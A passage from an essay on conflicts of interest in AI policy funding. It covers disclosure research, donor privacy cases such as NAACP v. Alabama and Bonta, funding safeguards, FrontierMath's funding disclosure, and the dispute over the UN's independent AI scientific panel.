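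The experiment is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a cure, but it left out some of the ways disclosure could help. Its advisers couldn't turn down the conflicted payment and had no reputation to lose, whereas a think tank can refuse a grant and hopes to brief the same office again next year. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and gave better advice as a result.

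The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. An aide reading a report alone would probably feel less of this pressure than one meeting its author.

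Experts don't reliably discount by the right amount either. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for its trial as when the National Institutes of Health had, and they penalised rigorous trials for company funding as heavily as weak ones. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) gave a randomly chosen group of a medical journal's reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. The statements, however, made no difference to the average rating across about 3,000 reviews.

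An aide can't tell from a donor's name how many unwelcome studies a think tank dropped, and seeing the name can lead readers to assume too much. In its 2026 announcement, Quincy says its funding figures "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the American war against Iran. It is just as plausible that funders chose think tanks that already held such views. I expect disclosure of AI money to help most by deterring funders and recipients from arrangements they would be embarrassed to publish.

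### The case for donor privacy

In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. The organisation had shown that members lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became public, so forced disclosure could deter people from exercising their right to associate.

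The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors, generally those giving more than $5,000. It promised to keep the names confidential, but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the donor forms online. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three because California collected far more names than it needed to investigate fraud. The foundation that brought the case belongs to the Koch network, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP's legal defence fund also supported it.

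This argument is strongest for people with little power. An engineer at an AI company might reasonably fear for their job after giving $500 to a group that wants to shut down the company's main project. In some countries, think tanks have more to fear from the state. On Think Tanks' *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session* reports that 21 percent of think tanks in Latin America and the Caribbean cite government hostility as an obstacle, compared with 8 percent worldwide. That may help explain why Latin America's disclosure rate is as low as North America's.

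The case for anonymity is much weaker for a billionaire who supplies half of an institute's budget than for an engineer who makes a small donation. A law could require disclosure only above a high threshold, with exceptions for donors who could show a serious threat. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Bonta* doesn't settle whether such a law would survive, since California wanted the names for law enforcement and not to inform the public. The Court has upheld disclosure by people who pay for election advertising. The House could avoid much of the legal risk by asking its invited witnesses about private grants as well as government ones.

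### Safeguards beyond disclosure

The AI Now Institute criticizes technology companies, so its ban on corporate donations removes an obvious conflict of interest. But the ban also makes the institute more dependent on foundations, which, like companies, can stop giving.

The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, accepts company money but treats it as general support, so a company can't pay for a particular project. It also set out to give companies and nonprofits equal numbers of board seats. Those rules limit what any one company can demand. But the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that the partnership changed its corporate members' behaviour.

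**Unrestricted grants and several funders.** An unrestricted grant protects a think tank only until it has to think about renewal. Having several donors makes it easier to offend one. Suppose a think tank has reserves worth 21 months of spending, as CNAS did, and makes no cuts. The reserves would last two and a half years if it lost a donor who supplied 70 percent of its budget, and more than 17 years if the donor supplied 10 percent. But ten donors who share an opinion may all leave over the same report. AI safety groups would struggle to find ten large donors of any kind, since most of the field's philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving.

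In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and somebody else chooses the projects, so no recipient owes its grant to a single donor. The British government's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI do what people intend, had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropy by February 2026. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines a grant of up to £697,756 from the project to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the project's advisory board. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants. That separation is useful, but an adviser who helps set a fund's priorities can still influence who wins. The government didn't answer a question about what interests the advisers had declared.

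**Public funding** replaces a donor's preferences with a government's. RAND received $1.4 billion of the $1.49 billion that the US government gave the think tanks in Quincy's study over five years. Governments can also withdraw money abruptly, as think tanks around the world found in 2025 when the Trump administration cancelled 83 percent of the programmes at USAID, the American aid agency.

Before accepting funding, a researcher can insist on the right to publish any result and to name the funder. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the plans for 44 company-sponsored drug trials and found that in half of them the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these restrictions.

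OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test in 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. This doesn't show that OpenAI obtained the score dishonestly. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the arrangement.

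Registering studies before they begin goes further, because it lets outsiders count those that are never published. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials and main outcomes in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine over those decades may have contributed to the drop, but registration would have made it harder to pick out a flattering result. A public register of AI audit studies would have revealed the 83 that the company in the earlier example left out. Registration would do less for a think-tank essay on whether to race China, because such an essay has no result to register.

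### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to report each year on the technology's risks and benefits. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended that the panel's central expert committee have no direct ties to industry or government, but the 40 members include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reported that Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee over alleged links to a state-owned bank.

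The UN relied on disclosure instead of a ban. The UN's *FAQ* explains that members must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Kahl adds that the UN assessed declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from particular decisions.

Outsiders couldn't check how well this worked. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the report, published in July 2026, the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions, and left out members' declarations. The paper also notes that the panel warned about developers testing their own systems, but relied heavily on developers'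 evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

Tucker and colleagues said they had no evidence of capture and didn't doubt the members' integrity. Their critique disclosed its own ties to the subject. Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the site that published the critique has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published on 25 September 2026, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times exposed the ties.

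That acknowledgement is less damning than it sounds, because a disclosure system is supposed to find conflicts and a panel of leading AI experts with none would be hard to assemble. It matters more whether members with a conflict stepped aside from the relevant work. Ties through donors are also less direct than a salary. LawZero's early donors included Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric Schmidt and his wife, and both Tallinn and Schmidt invested early in Anthropic. LawZero has a reason to keep its donors happy, but it doesn't gain directly when Anthropic does well. The panel member employed by Google DeepMind has a more direct tie, since the panel has to assess that company. The UN had announced that appointment in February.

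The members' interests also differ. Tucker and colleagues complained that the preliminary report put catastrophic risk ahead of existing harms, in line with the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. In September, several of the UN's experts warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric (New Vision, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). One of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". A suspicious reader could attribute the report's emphasis to philanthropists and Barral's remark to Google, but that wouldn't show that either was wrong.

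Other scientific bodies offer several models for handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish every declaration, set up a committee that can require recusal, and pool governments' contributions so that no country pays for a particular piece of work.

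Publishing the declarations might put off some candidates, especially since the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay. But more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, so the UN could probably still fill them if a few candidates dropped out.
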